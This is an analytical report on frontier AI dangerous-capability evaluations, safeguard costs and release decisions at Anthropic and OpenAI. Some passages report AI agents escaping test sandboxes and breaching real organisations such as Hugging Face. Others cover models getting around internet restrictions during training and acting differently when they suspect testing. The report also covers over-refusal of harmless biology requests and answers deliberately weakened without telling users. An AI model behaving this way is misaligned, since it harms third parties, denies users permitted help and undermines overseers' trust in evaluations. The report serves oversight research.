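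The trial is no better as evidence that today's models are dangerous. The interval for the estimated benefit includes zero, and getting further through a procedure doesn't mean finishing it. Participants also started with a laboratory and a stock of materials, and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks. A large effect in a repeat with 2026 models would be a serious warning, but it would still not show that novices could obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and make a weapon.

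### An outside review of Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, outside reviewers published an assessment of Anthropic's CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1, which they noted depends heavily on human-intensive evaluations. They agreed, based on the public evidence, that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they thought this level of testing would be too shallow for more powerful models.

One objection was that these evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. If each expert has an even chance of recognising a model that is above CB-2, and their errors are independent, three experts will all miss it one time in eight, while ten will all miss it about one time in 1,000. The three chemists disagreed widely about Mythos 5.1, so different experts could easily have given a different result.

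The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours to predict how well RNA sequences would perform an unknown function and to design better ones. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes). The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a suitable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At those prices, a person who used all the time allowed had 6 to 15 times the model's resources, excluding the cost of the processor.

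Anthropic's system card gives some support to this objection. In another version of the test, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by another model, and it improved on every measure. The reports may have helped more than the larger budget, so the test doesn't show how much the budget mattered.

But a higher score on this test would probably not have changed the finding. Anthropic concluded that even with the small budget, Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers in the American labour market for this kind of work. It considers such ability necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. It based the finding mostly on weaknesses people noticed when working with the model, which had few original ideas and gave overly optimistic plans until someone challenged them. Better prompting helped somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

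The risk of missing a dangerous capability is therefore greater in the human-run evaluations. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were worse in the helpful-only version that red-teamers mostly used, and this modestly reduced its confidence. It also says that even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most scientific help out of a model.

One exercise in the system card suggests a more capable model. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease experts. Their teams scored slightly higher overall than the other three, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best team without a plant-disease expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure. This is weak evidence because there were only five teams, but it bears directly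 on whether AI can make up for missing expertise.

The reviewers were most concerned that no third party had checked the finding. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, graded the RNA designs, and external experts joined the red-teaming, but Anthropic reported no outside assessment of its whole argument on chemical and biological weapons, including the unpublished evidence.

Outside reviews can find problems in a developer's risk assessment. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claimed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that claim using non-public material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support it. The claim may still be true, but readers who saw only Anthropic's conclusion would have been more confident than the evidence justified.

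### When a miss matters most

In the earlier hypothetical example, a miss causes a loss of 95 if it leads the developer to remove the required safeguards, but only 20 if the developer keeps them and fails to add a stronger set. A false alarm also does less harm when the flagged model already has the required safeguards, although it could lead the developer to add a stronger set unnecessarily.

Missing a dangerous capability does little harm only if the safeguards work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dangerous uses despite the models' safeguards. Most participants used models that predate Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, so the figure doesn't show how well current classifiers work. But a developer that wrongly believes a model is harmless may also be slower to fix a weakness in its safeguards, so a miss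 can do harm even when the safeguards stay in place.

Required safeguards may also change how hard a developer looks for dangerous capabilities. Ho and Berg point out that AI companies have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, because a worrying result creates extra work and delay. That incentive is weaker if the model will get the same safeguards whatever the result. Anthropic's published CB-1 scores for Mythos 5.1 fit this idea. Several were above the company's own cut-offs, but the model was going to get the CB-1 protections regardless.

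The same developer also has less reason to test thoroughly. Anthropic's policy is to skip costly trials when they are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is sensible for any single model, but over several models it could leave the company with little fresh evidence about how much novices can do. Bova and colleagues' model suggests that the estimate would then fall further behind.

Developers again have an incentive to avoid a worrying result at the next threshold, where such a result would bring new requirements. For Mythos 5.1, that threshold was CB-2. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of it but expanded the model's biology safeguards anyway, which weakened the incentive somewhat. The incentive is probably strongest under a rule that lets developers remove safeguards after a reassuring result, because a developer then saves money and wins back customers if the test misses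 a danger. A miss also does the most harm under such a rule, so there is a good case for having someone other than the developer run the test.

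## What do unneeded safeguards and the tests themselves cost?

In the earlier invented example, safeguarding a harmless model cost 5 and running the test cost 0.5, while safeguarding a dangerous model was worth 95. Developers have published real figures for parts of both costs. Most of these figures come from models that the developer considers dangerous, but the same classifiers would block similar requests and need a similar amount of computing on a harmless model.

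### Who pays for a needless safeguard

Users notice blocked requests first. When a classifier flags a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models in the company's own apps, a weaker Claude model answers instead, so the user loses only the difference in quality between the two answers. That difference is probably small for someone asking about a blood test but could be large for someone designing a drug. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company's protein designers did parts of their work about ten times as fast with Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5. This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests how much a biologist might lose when the classifier flags a request.

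When a safeguard blocks a request in the middle of a long task, the user can lose more than one answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users had whole sessions stopped partway through by harmless requests. The developer loses business too. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

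Those users knew what had happened, but Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that deliberately weakened some answers to AI researchers and developers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A hidden false positive can do more damage than an open refusal, because the user has no reason to ask another model and may build on a poor answer.

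Safeguards can also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For businesses that can't accept this, it is developing a version of the monitoring that runs on the customer's own storage.

Safeguards also require a good deal of labour from the developer. In 2025, Anthropic said it vets exempt users, rewards people who report jailbreaks, hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials, and prepares rapid responses to new attacks. There seems to be no public figure for the cost of this work or of the security that protects the weights.

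Much of that expense doesn't grow with each new model, though. A company that already has a vetting team and a reward programme can extend them to another model fairly cheaply, and it would protect its weights from competitors even if the model were harmless. The first model is therefore likely to be the most expensive to safeguard. If a later model turns out to be harmless, most of the waste may come from blocked requests.

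### How often classifiers block requests

In the newest figures, from early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

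When Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, Axios reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. The 85% may be the same improvement that Anthropic had announced for Fable 5 in August, so multiplying the reductions for the two releases could count it twice. These percentages also don't show how many harmless requests the classifiers still block.

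*BioFirewall* (2026), a study of how to screen biological designs made with AI, reports how often Claude models refused to engage with 100 harmless stand-in sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the toxin stand-ins, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Because screening is protective work, even the refusals on toxin stand-ins could hinder defenders. The refusals may come partly from how Anthropic trained the models rather than from separate classifiers, and ordinary users would rarely make such requests.

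Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). This figure dates from the model's launch in June 2026 and is the closest thing to an overall rate for ordinary use. It includes activations for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers.

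Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They built a system at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and ran it alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those were presumably harmful, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged would be lower still.

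The gap between 5% and 0.05% is smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of queries. If each query has a 0.05% chance of being flagged and a session contains 50 queries, about 2.5% of sessions will have at least one flag. Fable 5's classifiers also covered more subjects and blocked nearly everything in biology.

### What classifiers add to the computing bill

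The system that Cunningham and colleagues built uses little computing because it runs its more demanding classifier only on suspicious exchanges. A probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it writes an answer, checks every exchange. The probe needs almost no extra computing because the model has already produced that activity. If the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it.

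Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three others. Computing costs are relative to the oldest design, and the last column shows the number of serious weaknesses attackers found per 1,000 attempts.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Real queries flagged | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
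| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system in 2025, a fall of almost 90%. But when they measured the older type of design themselves, it flagged only 0.073% of queries. The newest design flags about a third fewer queries than that, but more than the two intermediate designs. The gains in robustness and compute efficiency are more impressive than the reduction in false positives.

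Anthropic reports that the first system raised computing costs by 23.7%. If the oldest design in the table added about as much, the newest would add roughly 0.8% (3.5% of 23.7%). This estimate is rough because the two systems protected different models, but extra computing is now probably a minor part of the cost of an unneeded classifier.

The average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused most often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the first system, found that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. If errors are independent, someone who asks ten questions like MMLU's has a 14% chance of at least one block, while a specialist who asks ten like GPQA's has a 95% chance.

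Larger classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests at the same level of robustness. A developer can therefore use some of its savings to run a larger classifier and block fewer chemists by mistake.

### How Fable 5 came to block less biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and expected this to frustrate legitimate users. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Launching with the broad classifier let programmers and others outside biology use the model straight away.

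The company then spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should allow, adding detailed descriptions of harmless uses. It asked internal and external experts for comments, made new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Finally, it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

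In Anthropic's testing, the August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead of Fable 5, by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and give clinicians more support. The classifier still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research or drug development.

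The capability evaluation did not cause this improvement. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The company still judged the model dangerous and kept a biology classifier, but improved how the classifier separates requests to block from requests to allow.

The evaluations may have helped indirectly, for example by showing which areas of biology needed the tightest restrictions, but Anthropic doesn't mention this and attributes the change to rewriting and retraining the classifier. Evaluations are more clearly relevant to choosing the substitute model that answers flagged biology questions, which was Opus 4.8 at launch and is now the newer Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 suitable because it is capable but weaker than Fable 5 in biology, and establishing that requires comparing the models.

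A better classifier also reduces the benefit of a capability evaluation that shows the classifier is unneeded. Suppose the original classifier blocks 1,000 biology requests a day on a harmless model. An evaluation that led the developer to remove it would let all 1,000 through. If a better classifier had already cut the number of blocked requests by 85%, removing it would let only 150 more through. In the earlier invented case, if better classifiers reduced the loss from unneeded safeguards from 5 to 1, a test that could remove them would be worth running only if the chance that the model was dangerous were at most 2%, rather than 17%.

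The 85% comes from Anthropic's own testing and covers all biology fallbacks, not only the mistaken ones. A classifier can also reduce fallbacks by letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic says it checked for this, but the announcement gives no before-and-after figures for missed harmful requests, so outsiders can't tell how much safety, if any, the company gave up.

### Letting vetted researchers through

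Anthropic checks the identity of virologists and drug developers whom the new classifier still blocks, and gives approved organisations access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. It runs one access programme for life scientists and another for cybersecurity. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that both had recently expanded. Mythos has the same list price as Fable, so an approved laboratory doesn't pay more per word for the looser safeguards.

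Vetting users lets developers block fewer legitimate requests, because a classifier can only judge the request, while a vetting team can also consider the person. A question about growing a virus looks the same whether a vaccine researcher or an attacker asks it. If the developer knows the question comes from an established vaccine laboratory, it can allow an answer that it would refuse to an anonymous user.

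However, vetting takes time to set up, and researchers lose the model's help in the meantime. On 27 August 2026, almost three months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic wrote that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to its Opus models for now. It was working with the US government on access to Mythos for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. By November, biomedical research organisations could apply.

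Some people with good reasons to use the model will never apply or won't qualify, such as a student with no laboratory or a small company with weak security. Access can also stay too narrow to do much good. By June, about 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability limited to 200 organisations hardly affects the industry as a whole, while wide availability lets defenders work as fast as attackers.

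One compromise is to offer the model inside a product that does only one job. According to Help Net Security, business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and tracks whether the flaws have been fixed. This gives them much of the defensive benefit without open-ended access to the model.

Each exemption from the safeguards adds some risk if the model is dangerous, because an approved user may be malicious or have their credentials stolen. Exemptions add little risk if the model is harmless, but vetting users is then wasted effort. A capability evaluation could in principle spare a harmless model's users the vetting, while vetting recovers part of what users lose to unneeded safeguards even if nobody learns that the model was harmless.

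### What the tests cost

No developer appears to have published the total cost of evaluating a frontier model's dangerous capabilities, but some descriptions of individual exercises are detailed enough to roughly estimate what those exercises cost.

Experts' time is a large part of the cost of testing. If the five biologists and their AI specialists worked all 16 hours, the crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1 took 160 hours of skilled work. At the MCNAIR reviewers' rate of $150 to $250 an hour, that would have cost $24,000 to $40,000, not counting the grading of the plans. Money is probably less of a constraint than the supply of experts. Few biologists are qualified for this work, and an expert testing the model can't spend those hours improving its classifier.

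A trial in a real laboratory costs far more. Hong and colleagues' trial took about 1,200 person-weeks, if all the novices stayed to the end. Even at a hypothetical $500 a week per person for pay, materials and supervision, it would have cost about $600,000. The results also came too late to inform decisions about the models tested, because developers had already released stronger ones.

The computing for a single task costs little. The same reviewers estimated $50 for the RNA test. Large automated tests cost more because they repeat the work many times. Anthropic's test of whether Mythos 5.2 could rediscover known software flaws covered 1,829 of them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a list price of $40 per million output tokens, so one complete run would cost about $73,000 if each attempt used a million. Anthropic presumably pays less than its customers do for its own computing.

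Safeguard tests can use more labour than some capability evaluations, but they are part of the work that safeguards require. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the newest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its release. If the model is harmless, the developer has wasted those hours, and skipping the capability evaluation wouldn't have saved them.

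Delaying release could matter more than the expense of the tests, because users can't benefit from the model and the developer can't sell it until it is released. But a flagged model needs safeguards anyway, and the developer can test the model while preparing them. If the classifiers take six weeks to prepare, a two-week evaluation adds no delay, and an eight-week evaluation adds two weeks unless the developer finishes it during a limited release.

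Safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to test a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent evaluators struggled to test Fable 5. Most used it through the API, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless they had set up a substitute model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts, and the coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model gave each answer, and if they didn't, they could easily have mistaken Opus 4.8's abilities for Fable 5's.

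### Harm done during testing

Capability evaluations, like medical tests, can themselves do harm. A CT scan for calcium in the arteries exposes every patient to some radiation, including those whose treatment stays the same. In 2026, cybersecurity evaluations harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part, when models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real systems outside the tests.

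Between 11 and 13 July, agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's independent investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

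Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that month that harmful software from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

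The organisations affected by these incidents had to investigate and repair their systems, and the total cost of that work doesn't seem to be public. The developers lost weeks of training, and Anthropic also temporarily lost some of its testing. The companies used the pauses to improve their controls, but they might have made the same improvements with less disruption if the incidents hadn't happened.

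Hugging Face bore the harm of a test whose results were mainly useful to OpenAI. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate the harm from testing.

Testing is also likely to do the most harm when the model is good at breaking into systems, which is the ability a cybersecurity evaluation measures. A developer therefore can't assume that testing its next, more capable model will do only as much harm as past tests did on average. In the earlier invented case, a test that could lead the developer to remove safeguards had a net value of about 1.7 for a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a breach during testing does harm of 20 on the same scale, an 8% chance of one roughly cancels that value.

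### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Defenders of testing can reply that the evaluations exposed behaviour that would otherwise have appeared later, among many more users. This has some support from September, when OpenAI announced another, broader pause after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during a training run, not an evaluation. A developer that gave up capability evaluations would avoid only part of the risk, because it would still have to train its models and let its staff use them.

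The reply works less well when the developer is slow to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI did not establish until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic disclosed its incidents seven weeks after it had released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5 to the public. A test can provide a warning before release only if someone checks in time what the model did during the test.

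Later tests show how a developer can study the same behaviour more safely. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Help Net Security reports, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic could measure this improvement without waiting for another company to report a break-in.

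The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Better containment makes testing safer, but it can make the tests less informative. A cybersecurity evaluation without internet access can't do the same damage, but it resembles a real attack less closely and might miss an ability that depends on live systems. Developers can recover some realism by building copies of real networks, at further expense. Much of the expense may not be due to the evaluation, however, because a developer that trains its models offline, as OpenAI now thinks it should, needs strong containment anyway.

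## Which release decisions have evaluations changed?

Since May 2025, capability evaluations have almost certainly changed the release of at least two frontier models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. In both cases, the developer became stricter after finding out how well the model could attack computer systems. In biology, developers already had safeguards ready, and most evaluation results did not change them.

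Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without its tests, so any claim about that involves some guesswork. The guesses in the fifth column below rest on clues such as plans the developer announced before testing the model, how it treated its previous model, and how its decisions compared when it released two models together. The last column gives a rough degree of confidence in each guess. Most rows concern a single field, because a developer can add cyber safeguards to a model without changing its biology safeguards.

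| Release | Safeguards planned beforehand | Evaluation's finding | What the developer did | Probably without the evaluation | Change | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology (May 2025) | ASL-3 for Anthropic's next top model | Could not rule out the ASL-3 threshold | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | Unchanged | Fairly sure |
| Claude Sonnet 4, biology (May 2025) | ASL-3 ready, but not promised for this model | Below the threshold | Stayed on ASL-2 | ASL-3, if Anthropic followed its policy strictly | Downward, probably | Unsure |
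| ChatGPT agent, biology (July 2025) | Stronger biology safeguards, from June | Inconclusive | Treated it as High | The same | Unchanged | Unsure |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber (February 2026) | Unclear | Inconclusive | Treated it as High | The same, or the lighter safeguards of earlier models | Unchanged or upward | Very unsure |
| Claude Mythos Preview, cyber (April 2026) | None that the policy required | Finds and exploits unknown flaws by itself | Gave access only to selected partners | General release | Upward | Fairly sure |
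| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, biology (June 2026) | CB-1 protections | CB-1 but not CB-2 | Added limits on dual-use biology research | CB-1 protections only | Upward, probably | Unsure |
| Claude Fable 5.1, biology (September 2026) | Those of Fable 5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 | Kept those of Fable 5 | The same | Unchanged | Fairly sure |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber (September 2026) | Those for a High model | Critical | Delayed it and restricted its strongest features | Safeguards for a High model, somewhat strengthened | Upward | Fairly sure |
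| Claude Sonnet 5.5, biology (September 2026) | Unclear | Well below Opus 5.5 on novel weapons | Gave it Opus 5's safeguards, not Opus 5.5's broader ones | Either set | Unchanged or downward | Very unsure |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, biology (October 2026) | Unclear | Weaker than Opus 5 | Gave it Opus 5's safeguards | The same | Unchanged | Fairly sure |

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together in May 2025, after putting both through the same process. It applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 and left Sonnet 4 on ASL-2, the less strict tier that had covered all its earlier models. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights against opportunistic theft.

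The tests did find a difference between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed, and biodefence experts graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the two models, the control group scored 25% and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. People with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as the control group.

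Anthropic treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable, a stricter limit than the fivefold mark that Ho and Berg criticised. Both models were below 2.8, but Anthropic considered Opus 4 too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That seems reasonable because the result was imprecise. The two scores used to calculate the Opus 4 ratio each had a margin of 13 percentage points, and at the extremes of those margins the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

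Several outside red-teamers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons.

Yet Opus 4 would probably have launched with ASL-3 protections even if it had scored no better than Sonnet 4 on these evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to give its next, most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to need practice.

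Anthropic said it could later remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It doesn't seem to have done so by February 2026, when its *Risk Report* (2026) named Sonnet 4, a weaker model than Opus 4, as the most capable of its models that had only ASL-2 protections.

For Sonnet 4, the evaluation probably did change the decision. Anthropic explained that its policy required the higher tier unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. A quick comparison with Sonnet 3.7 couldn't have shown this, because Sonnet 4 was generally more capable. Without an evaluation, a strict reading of the policy would have put Sonnet 4 under ASL-3 as well. Because of the evaluation, Sonnet 4's users avoided the new classifiers for at least nine months. Whether that was good depends on whether Sonnet 4 was really harmless.

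The guess is still uncertain, because Anthropic had promised the early protections only for its most advanced model and might have found an easier argument for leaving Sonnet 4 without them.

### Precaution at OpenAI

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks online for its users, as High in biology. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution in both cases, before it had established that the model was above the threshold.

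This kind of precaution makes it hard to tell what role the test played. If safeguards are required whenever danger can't be ruled out, a model with an inconclusive result gets the same safeguards it would have had without the test.

Developers don't apply this rule to every model, so an inconclusive result close to a threshold may be what makes them cautious. Such a result seems less likely to have been the reason for caution with ChatGPT agent. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that in June 2025, as OpenAI's models approached the High threshold for biology, the company set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security. ChatGPT agent came out a month later and would probably have received much the same protection whatever its scores.

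GPT-5.3-Codex is a harder case because it was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI would otherwise have treated it like the previous model, the evaluation may have moved it up to High. But the evaluation didn't change the decision if OpenAI had already planned to apply the new safeguards to its next strong coding model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and exploited them without human help. Because of these findings, Anthropic decided to offer the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work.

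Anthropic's policy did not require this decision. It covers the risks of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model itself, and automated research, but not cyberattacks by users. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from the policy.

Biological risk doesn't explain the decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release either. Anthropic applied classifiers for CB-1, as it had with earlier models, and thought the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if everyone had access. Its previous top model, Claude Opus 4.6, was generally available, and Mythos Preview probably would have been too without the cyber findings.

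There are two reasons not to be completely sure. Anthropic attributes the decision "largely" to the model's cyber abilities, so it may also have had other motives. Engineers using the model every day might also have noticed how good it was at breaking software, even without a formal evaluation.

Critics disagreed about what the footnote implied. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes the view that the policy had failed to gate the release. A commenter suggested, more charitably, that the model posed one specific threat but lacked the general power the policy was meant to cover. On either reading, Anthropic acted on its own judgement, so it could choose differently the next time a model shows such skills, for example if a competitor is about to release something similar.

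The restriction was also fairly short. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, describes it as Anthropic's way of getting a Mythos-class model to the public with additional safeguards. Defenders therefore had exclusive access to this class of model for about nine weeks, compared with the 24 weeks that worked best for the same step in Landolt and colleagues' game. The comparison is loose because Fable 5's classifiers kept the public from using much of its hacking ability.

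### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, so its policy called only for the CB-1 protections. It still restricted the use of both models for biology research that could serve medicine or weapons.

Anthropic appears to have tightened safeguards for the first of these generations. Mythos Preview had not needed such broad limits, but Anthropic decided that its successor did. Evaluations may have been the reason, but the wider release is also a plausible explanation. Mythos Preview went to a few partners, while the new model went to the public as Fable 5, which could justify broader safeguards even if the model had gained no new knowledge of biology.

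The evidence on Fable 5.1 gave Anthropic little reason to change anything. Biology red-teamers who had tried both generations rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, and no expert has yet rated a Claude model as high as a world-leading specialist. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards, and almost certainly would have done so without the tests, since it had no obvious reason to weaken them for a more capable successor.

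Anthropic both tightened and loosened Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, so it would be misleading to call the whole release a tightening or a loosening. Fable 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 on Anthropic's cyber evaluations, and the company widened the safety margin of its classifiers in response. At the same time, it let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Opus 5 already allowed.

Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 may also have kept some models from being moved up. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already gave expert teams "significant help" if the old wording was read very literally. It argued that this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind. A stricter company could have kept the old wording and moved all of these models up.

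### GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all agentic use, including during training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires.

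Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two more previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

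On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. It released the model two days later but let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with other defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the new safeguards might stop other users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

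Without the evaluations, Astra would presumably have had the same kind of safeguards as Sol, which OpenAI rated High. They would have been somewhat stronger, because OpenAI had improved its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. The Critical finding explains the limits on Astra's strongest features much better than these routine improvements do.

OpenAI's stricter rules for internal work are harder to attribute to evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face in July as reasons for the company's added urgency. After that attack, the company would probably have isolated and monitored its models more closely even if Astra had scored badly on every test.

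OpenAI tightened its controls when it could not rule out Critical capability, 26 days before it announced a firm conclusion. The later tests could have led it to relax those controls, but they confirmed the suspicion instead. They also showed what the safeguards had to withstand. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors all use of Astra with tools for unauthorised behaviour, which takes significant computing power. Evidence that a model can break into well-protected systems by itself makes that use of computing power easier to justify.

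### Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5

The closest case to a reduction in safeguards in 2026 is Anthropic's treatment of Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic had given Opus 5.5 broad biology safeguards that also limit some legitimate research. It judged Sonnet 5.5 well below Opus 5.5 at the work needed for novel weapons, because Sonnet 5.5 struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. Anthropic therefore gave Sonnet 5.5 the narrower safeguards it had used for Opus 5.

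More general measures would not have suggested this. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. The two models were also close on three automated tests for CB-1. A developer that chose safeguards by overall capability might well have given both models the same ones. In that case, the evidence specific to novel weapons would have spared Sonnet 5.5's users some blocked requests.

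But Anthropic may give its cheaper models the same safeguards as an older flagship by default, in which case the test only confirmed what the company was already going to do. Either way, both models kept the CB-1 protections.

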